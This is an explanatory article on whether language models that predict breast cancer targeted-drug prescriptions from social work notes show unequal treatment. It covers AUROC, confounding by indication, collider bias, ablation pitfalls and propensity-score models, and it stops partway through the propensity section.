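# Predicting prescriptions from non-clinical text: what accuracy can and cannot show about unequal treatment

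## Treatment prediction, clinical need and the meanings of bias

Treatment prediction uses a statistical model to estimate from a patient's records whether they received a particular treatment. The input is usually medical information, such as diagnoses, laboratory results and doctors' notes. Some researchers instead test whether a model can predict the treatment from text that is supposed to contain no medical information. They reason that if it can, non-medical factors may be influencing prescriptions.

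In *Revealing the impact of social circumstances on the selection of cancer therapy*, Sun, Zack and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) found that hospital social workers' notes predicted better than chance which breast cancer patients had received targeted drugs (drugs that act on specific molecules in a cancer). Social workers write about family, housing and mood, which are not obvious reasons for prescribing a cancer drug. Whether the result shows that patients get unequal treatment depends on how the notes and prescriptions are connected, and on what "unequal" means.

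### How a model learns to predict a treatment

Researchers start with a piece of text and a label for each patient. The label comes from the prescription records and is 1 if the patient received the drug and 0 if not. The researchers then randomly divide the patients into three sets. Most patients go into a training set, and the rest go into a validation set, which helps with choices such as when to stop training, and a test set, which they do not use until the end. Sun and colleagues used a split of 8:1:1.

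The model has usually learned general patterns of language already, from a large body of scientific or medical writing. It takes in a note and puts out a number *p* between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that this patient got the drug. A loss function then measures how far off the estimate was. The common choice is cross-entropy, which for a label *y* equals

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

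For a treated patient, an estimate of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and an estimate of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, and repeats this over the whole training set many times.

This procedure does not take into account why a patient got the drug. Any wording that correlates with the label lowers the loss, whether it concerns an eviction or a hospice visit. The label also doesn't record why a patient did not get the drug. A 0 can mean that the drug cannot treat the patient's tumour, the insurer refused to pay, the patient said no, or the doctor never raised the subject.

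A large model can memorise its training notes, so it is also tested on patients it has never processed. If it does well on them, it has learned a pattern that holds beyond the training set, not just noise. But the test cannot show whether that pattern reflects unequal treatment, because a real pattern with an innocent explanation will appear in the test set just as reliably.

### What AUROC measures

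The usual score for such a model is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen treated patient above a randomly chosen untreated one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Five invented patients are enough to work one out by hand:

| Patient | Received the drug? | Model's score |
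|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 |
| B | yes | 0.6 |
| C | yes | 0.4 |
| D | no | 0.7 |
| E | no | 0.2 |

Three treated patients (A, B and C) and two untreated patients (D and E) make six pairs of one treated and one untreated patient. A scores higher than both D and E, while B and C each score higher than E but not D. The model therefore ranks four of the six pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

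The name comes from a graph that yields the same number. As a cut-off falls from 1 to 0, patients above it count as "predicted treated". The graph plots the share of treated patients above the cut-off (vertical axis) against the share of untreated patients above it (horizontal axis). Here the line rises to 1/3 when the cut-off passes A, runs right to 1/2 when it passes D, rises to 1 with B and C, and runs right to the edge with E. The area under the line is (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1), which is again 2/3.

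The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would not change it. This also makes it a fairer measure than the share of correct guesses. If 70% of patients receive a drug, a program that predicts "yes" for everyone is right 70% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every patient the same score. The best model of Sun and colleagues reached 0.721. It would score a randomly chosen treated patient from the test set above a randomly chosen untreated one about 72% of the time, which is clearly better than guessing but far from perfect.

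Suppose the doctor withheld the drug from D and E because it has no effect on their tumours. Now suppose instead that all five patients have the same tumour, and the doctor passed over D and E because they were poor. The table and the AUROC are the same in both cases. The AUROC measures how well the text separates treated from untreated patients, regardless of why the doctor treated some and not others.

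### Why a drug can be standard for one patient and useless for another

The first of those clinics is ordinary in breast cancer care. Laboratories routinely test breast tumours for HER2, a growth-related protein, and for receptors, proteins that the hormones estrogen and progesterone attach to. The results make up the tumour's receptor status. A hormone receptor-positive tumour can use those hormones to grow, so doctors often treat it with drugs that block them. A hormone receptor-negative tumour "probably won't respond" to such drugs, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Tests for Breast Cancer Biomarkers*. HER2 status similarly helps determine whether drugs aimed at HER2 will work.

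About four in five breast cancers are hormone receptor-positive, according to the American Cancer Society's *Breast Cancer Facts & Figures 2024-2025* (2024). About one in ten is triple-negative, meaning it lacks both hormone receptors and has no excess of HER2. Patients with these tumours have fewer targeted options. The National Cancer Institute's *Targeted Therapy for Breast Cancer* lists sacituzumab govitecan, and there are also drugs for patients with BRCA mutations.

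The National Cancer Institute counts tamoxifen, letrozole and other hormone-blocking pills as targeted therapies, along with the recent and very expensive drugs that the term brings to mind. The reason is historical, since the estrogen receptor was the first molecule that any targeted cancer therapy aimed at, according to the institute's archived fact sheet *Targeted Cancer Therapies*. A woman with a receptor-positive tumour may well take a targeted drug as part of routine care, while the same pill would probably do nothing for a woman with a triple-negative tumour.

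The other important medical fact is the cancer's stage, or how far it has spread, which doctors use to choose among treatments. In the CDC's *U.S. Cancer Statistics Female Breast Cancer Stat Bite*, which covers 2019 to 2023, about two in three cases were localized, meaning confined to the breast. About one in four had reached nearby tissue or lymph nodes, and 6% had spread to distant parts of the body. The American Cancer Society puts five-year relative survival above 99% for localized disease and at 32% for distant disease.

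A patient's clinical need consists of the medical facts that make a treatment appropriate for her, such as receptor status, stage, age and other illnesses.

### Difference, disparity and biased decision

Writers on this subject often run three claims together, and the evidence that would support them is not the same.

A treatment difference is any gap in how often two groups receive a treatment, whatever the cause. In the American Cancer Society's figures for 2017 to 2021, about 82% of White women's breast tumours were hormone receptor-positive, compared with 69% of Black women's. If doctors prescribed a hormone-blocking drug to every woman with a known receptor-positive tumour and to nobody else, the share of patients receiving it would be 13 percentage points higher among White women, even though every patient would have received appropriate treatment for her tumour.

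A disparity is, roughly, the part of a treatment difference that neither clinical need nor patients' preferences justify. For example, two women may have the same receptor-positive tumour at the same stage and want the same drug, but only one has insurance that covers it, and the other goes without. That difference is a disparity even if their oncologist recommended the drug to both in the same words.

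A decision is biased if it would have been different had the patient's social characteristics been different but her clinical need the same. Suppose both women have full insurance, but the oncologist learns that one is staying on a friend's sofa, assumes she will not keep up with daily pills, and leaves the drug out. The oncologist would have prescribed it if she had a settled address. This kind of bias does not require ill will, and the oncologist may even mean to spare her trouble.

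None of the three implies the others. Decisions can be biased without any difference in average treatment, if one doctor undertreats patients in unstable housing and a colleague overtreats them out of sympathy. A disparity can also exist when treatment rates are equal. If receptor-positive tumours are more common in one group than in another, but both groups receive hormone-blocking drugs at the same rate, some patients in the first group are not getting drugs they need.

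Published work can easily move from describing a difference in treatment to using words that imply unfairness. In *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) compared who received mechanical ventilation in the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. Black patients were less likely to receive it and spent less time on it, single patients received less than married ones, and older patients received more. The researchers call this "disparate treatment", which they describe as a term for unlawful discrimination in US labor law. But they measured a difference in treatment, and they note that older patients tend to need more care and that they could not separate intentional discrimination from other causes. Sun and colleagues also go from "systematic differences" to "significant disparities" within one abstract.

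### Need, circumstances, text and treatment

A causal diagram helps to distinguish these claims. In such a diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, give the standard vocabulary. A path is a chain of arrows linking two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A confounder is a common cause of the two variables under study. A mediator is a variable through which one of them affects the other.

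The diagram here needs four main variables: clinical need, social circumstances, text and treatment. Need affects treatment, for the reasons just given. It also affects the text, since a woman whose cancer has spread may well talk to her social worker about who will look after her children. Social circumstances affect the text because social workers write about them, but they also affect notes written for other purposes. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) found that a model could predict patients' self-reported race from nursing notes even after explicit indicators of race were removed.

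The dispute is over whether social circumstances also affect treatment. They could do so directly, through a doctor's judgement, or indirectly, through a mediator such as insurance. They can also affect clinical need. For example, Black women are the least likely to have their breast cancer found at the localized stage, and the American Cancer Society attributes much of the difference in stage to unequal access to screening and care.

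That leaves four ways for the text and the treatment to be connected, even if no doctor ever opens a social worker's note:

- text ← need → treatment
- text ← social circumstances → treatment
- text ← social circumstances → insurance → treatment
- text ← social circumstances → need → treatment

If the social worker wrote the note after the drug was in use, there is a fifth route, from treatment to text. An AUROC above 0.5 means that at least one of these routes carries information, but it does not show which. Need is a confounder because it influences both text and treatment, linking them without either affecting the other. Social circumstances are also a confounder, and interpreting the result as unequal treatment depends on the link running through them rather than through need.

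Epidemiologists have long struggled with a closely related problem, confounding by indication. Catalog of Bias' *Confounding by indication* describes the distortion that arises when a drug seems to cause an outcome that was really caused by the indication, the medical reason for giving the drug. In an example from a UCSF course text, doctors treating diabetics with high blood pressure had been giving diuretics to those with the worst cardiovascular disease. Patients who took diuretics therefore died of cardiovascular disease more often, which made the drugs look dangerous. Randomized trials later showed that the drugs reduced such deaths.

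In that example, the drug is the suspected cause and death is the outcome. In treatment prediction, the drug is the outcome and the text takes the place of the suspected cause, so the term does not apply exactly. But a similar problem arises. Patients who are sicker, or who differ in other ways, get different drugs, so anything else that goes along with their condition, including the wording of a note, will appear to be connected with the drug. Confounding by indication is not rare; one review cited by the Catalog of Bias found some in 17 of 23 observational studies of influenza vaccine.

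The standard remedy is to condition on the confounder, which means comparing only patients who are alike in it. If researchers compare women with the same receptor status, stage and other factors that determine clinical need, differences in need can't explain any predictive power that remains. This is difficult because, as *Core concepts in pharmacoepidemiology* (2022) stresses, the reasons for a prescription are complex and specific to the patient, and therefore hard to measure.

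Conditioning can also remove too much. If an analysis holds insurance fixed, its estimate excludes any disparity that works through insurance, even though patients still experience that disparity. Mediators are not always easy to identify. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* considers race and social position, where the answer may depend on timing. Social position at birth may be a confounder of race's effect on health, while position in adulthood, which most studies record, looks more like a mediator.

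Comparing only women diagnosed at the same stage can also introduce what Tennant and colleagues call collider bias. Suppose that poor access to screening and a fast-growing tumour both lead to late diagnosis. Among women diagnosed late, those who had good access are then more likely to have fast-growing tumours, because screening would have found slower ones earlier. The comparison thus creates a link between social circumstances and tumour growth that does not exist among patients as a whole. If tumour growth also affects the choice of drug and the researchers have no record of it, they can mistake this link for an effect of social circumstances on prescribing.

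The UCSF puzzle can be read in four ways. On the first reading, the notes are largely free of medical content, so the model's accuracy must come mainly from social circumstances and is a sign of unequal treatment. On the second, there are traces of clinical need throughout the notes, and the model detects those. On the third, need has to be held fixed, but insurance and referral to a specialist should not be, because a disparity may consist of exactly such things. On the fourth, prediction is the wrong tool for judging whether a decision was biased, because that depends on what the same patient would have received in other circumstances, and researchers should look instead at experiments that vary the circumstances and at how patients fared afterwards.

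## The case for reading accuracy as a sign of unequal treatment

If oncologists prescribed on clinical need alone, and social workers' notes contained no trace of that need, no model trained on the notes could predict prescriptions better than chance. So if a model does beat chance, the notes contain some information about clinical need, or oncologists prescribe partly on something else, or both. People who read accuracy as a sign of unequal treatment assume that the notes contain no such information, because social workers write about housing and family rather than tumours. They therefore conclude that oncologists don't prescribe on need alone.

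An invented example shows why the reasoning is attractive. Of 100 patients, 80 have receptor-positive tumours, and a doctor gives a hormone-blocking drug to exactly those 80. A quarter of the patients in each group, receptor-positive or not, have housing trouble, and the notes record only that. The doctor therefore treats 80% of the patients with housing trouble (20 of 25) and 80% of the rest (60 of 75), so the notes don't help predict who got the drug, and the AUROC is 0.5.

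Now suppose the doctor leaves five of the receptor-positive patients with housing trouble untreated. The treated share in that group falls to 15 of 25, or 60%, while it stays at 80% among the others. A model that gives lower scores to patients with housing trouble now has an AUROC of 0.60. The notes still contain nothing about tumours, and the model can predict prescriptions only because the doctor treats some patients differently.

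Inferring unequal treatment from prediction depends on two premises. The first is that the notes contain no information about clinical need or about the treatment itself. Suppose instead that 75 of the 100 patients had receptor-positive tumours and the doctor treated all of them, but housing trouble was more common among the receptor-negative patients (10 of 25, against 15 of 75). The doctor would be prescribing by receptor status alone, but the model's counts and its AUROC of 0.60 would be the same as before.

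The second premise is that anything else connecting the notes to the treatment is a social circumstance that ought not to affect care. But the connection could have other causes. A woman who came to UCSF once for a second opinion may have a short social work note and no prescription on file there, even if her local hospital gave her the drug. Another may have declined the drug and told her social worker why. The drugs in use and the style of notes also change over a decade, which could link notes to prescriptions even if patients' circumstances made no difference.

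Neither premise is absurd, and advocates of this reading also draw on evidence from outside the notes. Sun and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors' decisions varied with patients' socioeconomic status, race, gender and behaviour. Someone who accepts that research will find it easier to believe that a model has detected similar differences.

### What better-than-chance prediction establishes

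The statistical part of the argument is sound. It is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. The familiar versions compare averages or ranks, so they don't work on free text. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses a version that works on almost any kind of data. The researcher labels one sample 0 and the other 1, shuffles them together, and splits the result into a training set and a test set. She then trains a classifier to tell the samples apart and compares its accuracy on the test set with what guessing would produce.

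If the two samples come from the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than guess. With samples of equal size, its accuracy on *n* test cases is then roughly normally distributed, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4*n*). For 250 test cases the standard deviation is about 0.03, so an accuracy above 0.56 would occur by chance less than one time in twenty.

In treatment prediction, the two samples are the notes of treated patients and the notes of untreated patients. They have the same distribution exactly when text and treatment are statistically independent, meaning that knowing one does not help to guess the other. Researchers who check whether a classifier beats guessing are therefore running a hypothesis test, even if they don't intend to, as Ramdas (2016) points out in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*.

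The UCSF groups are unequal in size, so 1/2 is the wrong benchmark for plain accuracy. For the AUROC, chance is 0.5 whatever the group sizes. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain that the AUROC equals the Wilcoxon statistic, long used to test whether values in one population tend to be higher than in another. An AUROC reliably above 0.5 on patients the model was not trained on therefore shows that text and treatment are dependent. The researcher need not guess in advance which words matter or assume anything about how the scores are distributed.

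The test is much less informative when the classifier does no better than chance. In simulations, Rosenblatt and Benjamini (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, found that tests based on accuracy detect real differences less often than conventional multivariate tests do. The causes they examine include that accuracy is a coarse measure and that it uses the data inefficiently. Ramdas found a more favourable result in an idealised problem with two bell-shaped distributions, where the power of such a test improves at the best possible rate, though it may still fall short by a constant factor. A score near 0.5 can mean that there is no link, or that the classifier and the sample were not good enough to find one.

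### The UCSF study

Sun and colleagues identified 2,496 patients with social work notes on file whom UCSF had treated for breast cancer between 2012 and 2021. They labelled a patient as treated if her records contained at least one order or prescription for a targeted drug, a category that includes ordinary hormone-blocking pills. The label covers the whole period, so a patient counts as treated even if her only order or prescription came before a given note was written.

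Patients had a median of 11 notes. The researchers used BERT models, which turn a passage of text into a list of numbers and can process at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). They therefore used one note per patient, generally the longest. Some notes were still too long, since 22% had more than 400 words.

They fine-tuned six language models that other researchers had trained on scientific or clinical text, ran each five times and reported the median score. GatorTron, which was trained on clinical notes from the University of Florida, scored highest. UCSF-BERT, trained on UCSF's own notes, came second.

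To use more of each patient's file, the researchers also built a two-stage version of UCSF-BERT. They first trained the model on every note separately, giving each note its patient's label. They then joined the numerical summaries of up to three, five, eight or ten notes and trained a final layer on them. The model's AUROC rose from 0.675 with one note to 0.718 with up to eight.

| Input and model | AUROC | Macro F1 |
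|---|---|---|
| One note, GatorTron | 0.721 | 0.616 |
| One note, UCSF-BERT | 0.675 | 0.599 |
| One note, SciBERT (lowest AUROC of the six) | 0.616 | 0.532 |
| Up to eight notes, UCSF-BERT | 0.718 | 0.623 |
| Structured social data, random forest (best of four) | 0.519 | 0.483 |
| No input, random guesses in proportion to the classes | 0.504 | 0.525 |
| No input, always the more common class | 0.500 | 0.412 |

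The F1 score measures yes-or-no predictions instead of rankings. For treated patients, precision is the share of patients labelled "treated" who were treated, recall is the share of treated patients the model labels "treated", and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro F1 averages this score with the corresponding one for untreated patients, giving both groups equal weight. GatorTron's macro F1 of 0.616 is somewhat better than random guessing, and SciBERT's 0.532 is barely better. The models were noticeably better at ranking patients than at sorting them into two groups.

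Sun and colleagues emphasize the contrast between the notes and the structured data, the fields in a medical record that hold a category or a number. The fields available to them covered demographics, marital status and smoking, but not income or education, and no field records whether a patient has someone to drive her to the clinic. Two women may both be recorded as "married" when one's husband looks after her and the other's hits her. Sorting such details into categories by hand would take a lot of time, but a language model can learn from the notes directly.

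Free text can record social details that the usual fields miss, which is a good reason to work with it. This also helps the case for unequal treatment, because it explains how social circumstances could matter a great deal even though the usual fields show no effect. But a social worker can write down anything that comes up in a conversation with a cancer patient, including medical information, and that information could be why the notes are more predictive than the fields. No model in the study received the patients' receptor status or stage, so the study can't show how much the notes add to them.

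### The checks against luck and leakage

To check that the models did better than chance, the researchers compared them with three dummy classifiers, which ignore the notes. One always predicts the more common class, one guesses each class in proportion to its frequency, and one guesses both classes equally often. Their AUROCs were between 0.500 and 0.504, as expected. Oddly, the two guessing classifiers had a macro recall of 0.60, almost as high as GatorTron's 0.611, although random guessing should average 0.5. The AUROC is therefore the safer basis for saying that the models beat chance.

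Dummy classifiers can rule out luck but not leakage, which occurs when the notes contain information that reveals the treatment or the medical reasons for it. Fewer than 10% of the notes mentioned drugs, and the researchers replaced each drug name on their list with the word "drug". This is a modest precaution, because in their own example a sentence saying that the patient was given tamoxifen becomes one saying that she was given a drug, which is still quite a strong hint.

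They therefore also measured performance on notes that mentioned no drugs and found it similar. This is the most persuasive check, because it shows that drug names cannot account for most of the result. An outside clinician also looked through 50 randomly chosen notes and found one mention of a targeted drug, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as about one note in ten. More importantly, both checks covered only drug mentions, and a note that mentions no drug can still mention a scan, a mastectomy or a move to hospice care.

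### How precise the 0.721 is

The published tables give no margin of error, but Hanley and McNeil's formula provides a rough one. For an AUROC of *A*, with *m* treated and *n* untreated patients in the test set, the squared standard error is

[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*mn*).

Here *Q*₁ is the chance that two randomly chosen treated patients both score above one untreated patient, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one treated patient scores above two untreated ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as *A*/(2 − *A*) and 2*A*²/(1 + *A*).

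The test set was a tenth of the 2,496 patients, or about 250. If it had the same mix as the cohort table in the preprint, about 190 of them were treated and 60 were not. With *A* = 0.721, *Q*₁ is 0.564, *Q*₂ is 0.604, and the standard error is about 0.034, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.65 to 0.79. This range accounts for chance variation in which patients were in the test set, but not in which patients the model was trained on.

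A score of 0.721 is too high to be plausibly explained by chance, so the notes and the prescriptions are dependent. If they were unrelated, the standard error would be about 0.043, and 0.721 would lie five standard errors above 0.5. Reporting the best of six models inflates the result a little, but even SciBERT's 0.616 has a range of about 0.54 to 0.69, which is entirely above 0.5.

Smaller differences are less certain. The gain from one note to eight is 0.043, not much more than one standard error, and the scores for up to three, five, eight and ten notes (0.707, 0.702, 0.718 and 0.706) do not rise steadily. The one-note and eight-note versions were presumably tested on the same patients, and Hanley and McNeil warn that such comparisons need a paired analysis, which is more sensitive but requires each patient's scores.

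The best result from the structured data, 0.519, has a range of about 0.44 to 0.60, so it does not show that marital status and the other structured variables are unrelated to treatment. A weak link could easily go unnoticed in 250 patients.

The share of patients who were treated is also uncertain. The article gives it as 70%, but in the preprint's cohort table Sun and colleagues count 1,899 treated patients out of 2,496, which is 76%. The share can also be inferred from some of the scores, because a program that predicts "treated" for everyone has a macro precision of exactly half the treated share. The dummy classifier, which always picks the most common class, scored 0.350, which implies 70%. A support vector machine using the structured data appears to have done the same thing, and its score of 0.383 implies 77%. The models using notes and those using structured data may therefore have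 been tested on different mixes of patients. This hardly affects the main result, since the standard error for GatorTron would be 0.033 instead of 0.034 with 70% treated, but it makes the comparison between the two kinds of data less reliable than it looks.

The same table shows very little difference by race. White patients made up 59.8% of the treated group and 59.5% of the untreated group, and Asian patients made up 18.0% and 18.4%. Targeted drugs went to 80% of Black patients, 76% of White patients and 76% of Asian patients. The rate for Hispanic patients was lower, at 71%, but chance could explain that gap. Married and single patients had similar rates, at 76% and 75%. The rate for widowed patients was higher, at 84%, but they are likely to be older, and age is part of clinical need.

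Treatment rates in this cohort are similar across racial groups, so the model's accuracy does not reflect a familiar racial gap. Someone who reads accuracy as a sign of unequal treatment can fairly answer that similar rates may conceal a disparity if the groups differ in need, and that the purpose of using notes was to find circumstances the standard fields miss. But the recorded characteristics supply almost no evidence of unequal treatment in this cohort, so that evidence has to come from the notes.

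### What the researchers conclude and concede

Sun and colleagues conclude that notable disparities in treatment "can be attributed to social determinants of health", meaning circumstances such as income, housing and family support. They are more careful elsewhere in the article, where they write of a "potential association", acknowledge that predictive models do not establish causality, and suggest using the results as hypotheses to guide improvements in care.

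Two of their concessions are important for the first premise. They included notes from any time, without checking whether each was written before or after therapy began, and they accept that "underlying conditions might bias the topics discussed in these notes". A note from the third year of a woman's treatment may describe her life on the drug. In that case the drug has influenced the text, and the model's success is not evidence of why she was prescribed it.

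The researchers also concede that unrecorded factors may influence which patients see a social worker. Only a small proportion of breast cancer patients had social work notes. The researchers argue that this makes the finding more intriguing, since the model could distinguish between patients even within a group that may already have faced more hardship than most. Their argument has some merit, because a narrower range of circumstances usually makes prediction harder. The link might therefore be stronger among breast cancer patients generally.

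But selection can also create a link between patients' circumstances and their disease, through the same collider bias that can arise when researchers compare only women diagnosed at the same stage. If clinics refer patients to social workers because either their lives are difficult or their cancer is serious, the referred patients with comfortable lives will tend to have serious cancers. A note describing a supportive family and a secure income would then be evidence of a more serious cancer.

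### What deleting words can reveal

The researchers also used a method called ablation to try to find out which social circumstances the model relied on. They listed keywords for 11 topics, deleted one topic's words at a time from the test notes, and measured how far the F1 score of the five-note model fell. A large fall was supposed to show that the topic was important.

Abuse history, risk of death and social support had the largest effects, and family and living conditions also had a clear effect. Consultations and telephone calls, which Sun and colleagues treated as neutral controls, mattered less, as did finance. The finance result is awkward because the article opens with the high price of targeted drugs and the moral problem this creates for doctors, and lists socio-economic factors among the critical contributors. Sun and colleagues suggest that social workers may seldom write explicitly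 about money, or that the model may miss the nuances.

The keyword lists match their topic names only loosely. In the preprint, the list for "risk of death" consists of words such as "suicide", "homicide", "murder", "bomber" and "convicted", together with the very general word "risk", although the name suggests prognosis. The score for "abuse history" is a score for all the words on its list, which include "history" and "drugs". Deleting these words removes references to violence, but also the word "history" in "family history of breast cancer". "Drugs" also appears in the list for medical factors.

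The scores also come from small samples. According to the preprint, the importance score is the fall in F1 for untreated patients only, and the test set had perhaps 60 of them. Words from the "risk of death" list appear in 10% of notes. If they appeared in the files of 10% of test patients, that would be about 25 people, including about six untreated patients. Changing the prediction for two or three of them could move the topic up or down the ranking.

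A deeper problem is that the researchers deleted the words only from the test set, so a model trained on complete sentences was tested on broken ones. For example, "patient has a history of abuse" became "patient has a of". The model may do worse because it has lost useful information, or simply because it wasn't trained on text like this.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much accuracy a model can lose because its inputs look unfamiliar. They took a standard image classifier that was right 76.7% of the time and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with a uniform value. Its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained the same kind of model from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way, and it reached 63.5%. The damaged pictures still held enough information to classify most of them, so most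 of the original drop came from their unfamiliar look.

They also ran a test on artificial data in which each case had 16 features, only four of them informative. When they removed the uninformative features first without retraining the model, its accuracy still fell quickly. When they retrained it, accuracy did not fall until they began removing the informative features. A fall in performance after deletion therefore does not prove that the deleted material was informative.

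Language models have the same weakness. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compares how much accuracy falls when the same words are removed from sentences in several ways. For BERT, blanking out the words' numerical representations left accuracy up to 10.45 percentage points lower than replacing the words with a mask symbol. Since the missing words were the same, the extra loss must have come from the method of removal.

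This matters most for long lists of common words. The "social support" list includes "social", "service", "support", "provide" and "help", and at least one of its words appears in 96% of notes. Deleting them all removes a lot of text from almost every note. Sun and colleagues adjusted their scores for how many notes mention a topic, but not for how many words each note loses. Deleting the same number of random words would have been a useful comparison, and so would retraining the model without each topic.

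A topic may have influenced treatment even if removing its words reduces accuracy only slightly. Hooker and colleagues point out that the same information may be present elsewhere in the input. If the words "income" and "insurance" are removed, a model may still be able to infer poverty from "shelter" or "employment". The low score for finance therefore does not show that money was irrelevant to treatment.

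Another result is a reason to doubt the topic ranking. Sun and colleagues found that the proportion of treated patients was about the same whichever topic the notes mentioned, and that simple models could not predict treatment from which topics were present. For example, patients whose notes mentioned abuse were about as likely as anyone else to get a targeted drug. The researchers take this to mean that context matters, which may be right. But a claim of unequal treatment needs a stated relationship of the form "patients in this situation receive the drug less often", and the study does not provide one.

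Even a perfect ablation would explain only the model's predictions, not the doctor's prescribing decisions. If social workers assess suicide risk more often when a cancer is advanced, words about suicide will help the model predict treatment because advanced cancer changes the prescription. This would be true even if the oncologist never considered the patient's state of mind.

### Stronger versions of the same argument

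A study of American judges comes closer to what the argument requires. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) looked at decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial, which by law should depend on the defendant's predicted risk. They trained an algorithm to predict the judge's decision from the mug shot alone. It accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation in detention that could be predicted from the available data. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters of its predictions, but by only 4.8 points between violent and nonviolent charges.

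This closely parallels the case of social work notes, because in both cases the input predicts a decision on which it seems to have no proper bearing. But Ludwig and Mullainathan did much more to find out why. They controlled for age, gender, race, skin colour and facial features that psychologists already knew about, and the algorithm kept most of its predictive power. They also examined whether defendants' underlying risk could explain the result, and tentatively concluded that judges were probably making errors because of defendants' faces.

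Their method of finding out what the algorithm had learned avoids some of the problems with ablation. They generated pairs of realistic faces that were as alike as possible except in the predicted chance of detention, rather than deleting parts of a face. People who looked at many such pairs learned to pick the face with the higher predicted chance nearly 70% of the time, and then described the difference in their own words. Their descriptions pointed to two features, which the researchers call "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced". Separate participants rated real mug shots for these features, and judges had more often released defendants who were rated higher on either one.

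Finally, the researchers randomly altered mug shots to look more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced, paired them with criminal records, and asked volunteers to act as judges. The volunteers were more likely to detain defendants shown in the less well-groomed and less heavy-faced versions. Because the alterations were random, differences in criminal record cannot explain this result. But it is evidence about volunteers, not judges, and Ludwig and Mullainathan leave the causal question about judges to later work. They present the procedure as a way to generate hypotheses. On that more modest reading, the UCSF result is also useful as a reason to look for unequal treatment in places the standard fields do not cover.

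A later UCSF study, *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants* (Robitschek, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), strengthens the argument by including some measures of clinical need. It covers 3,704 patients whom the hospital had evaluated for a liver transplant. A language model read each patient's evaluation notes and answered set questions about 23 social and psychological factors, such as whether the patient had a caregiver or stable housing. Its answers averaged 86% accuracy against expert readings of 101 notes.

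They then predicted which patients the hospital would put on the transplant waiting list. A model using clinical and demographic data, including a standard score for the severity of liver disease, had an AUROC of 0.616. Adding the social and psychological factors raised it to 0.717, so the notes contained information about the decision that the clinical measures in the model did not. Because each factor was named, the researchers could also report the direction and size of its association with listing. For example, concerns about the main caregiver were associated with an 8 percentage point lower chance of listing, with the other factors held fixed.

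This result is more informative than an AUROC from raw text, but liver transplantation is a special case. Organs are scarce, and transplant programmes officially assess patients' social support and substance use when deciding who should get one. These factors are therefore already known to affect listing, and whether they should is a matter of transplant policy. Oncologists have no comparable rule to follow when they prescribe tamoxifen.

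Robitschek and colleagues also found a reason to be wary of raw text. A simple model based on the words in the notes predicted whether the psychosocial evaluation would end in a recommendation for transplant better than the model based on the 23 factors (AUROC 0.91 against 0.87). They think leakage probably contributed, because the wording of a note can reveal the recommendation. Sun and colleagues' models also used the wording of the notes.

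## The case that the model is reading clinical need

Sceptics of the UCSF result accept that the notes predict prescriptions, but they think the model may be inferring clinical need indirectly, from mentions of grandchildren or lifts to chemotherapy. If so, ordinary good medicine would explain its accuracy.

The sceptics can draw on epidemiology, where researchers have long built models that predict who gets a treatment, though for a different purpose.

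### Propensity models and their accuracy

A propensity model uses recorded characteristics to estimate each patient's probability of receiving a treatment. Epidemiologists use this estimate, the propensity score, to study a drug's effects when they have no randomized trial. *Variable Selection for Propensity Score Models* (Brookhart, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2006) explains that among patients with the same score, treatment is unrelated to the characteristics in the model. If treated patients then do better than untreated patients with the same score, those characteristics cannot explain the difference, though one missing from the model still could.

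Westreich, Cole and colleagues (2010) argue in *The role of the c-statistic in variable selection for propensity score models* that a high c-statistic, or AUROC, is "neither necessary nor sufficient for control of confounding". They reject the assumption that a better predictor of treatment gives a better estimate of the drug's effect. Researchers rely on that assumption when they report the model's c-statistic as a sign that the model is adequate, as they often do.

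A model does not have to predict treatment accurately for confounding to be controlled. In a randomized trial, a coin toss decides who gets the drug, so no model can predict treatment much better than chance, yet there is no systematic confounding.

Simulations by Brookhart and colleagues show why a high c-statistic is not sufficient. They generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 500 patients each. One variable was a confounder, influencing both treatment and outcome, and another influenced only treatment. The true effect of treatment was 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, meaning it made the outcome about 1.65 times as frequent. They then estimated this effect with several propensity models.

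| Variables in the propensity model | c-statistic | Average error in the estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder only | 0.67 | −0.003 |
| Treatment-only variable | 0.76 | +0.734 |
| Both | 0.82 | −0.007 |
| No propensity model | – | +0.594 |

The model with the treatment-only variable predicts treatment better than the model with the confounder. But its estimate of the treatment effect is off by more than the size of the effect, which is a larger error than making no adjustment would produce.

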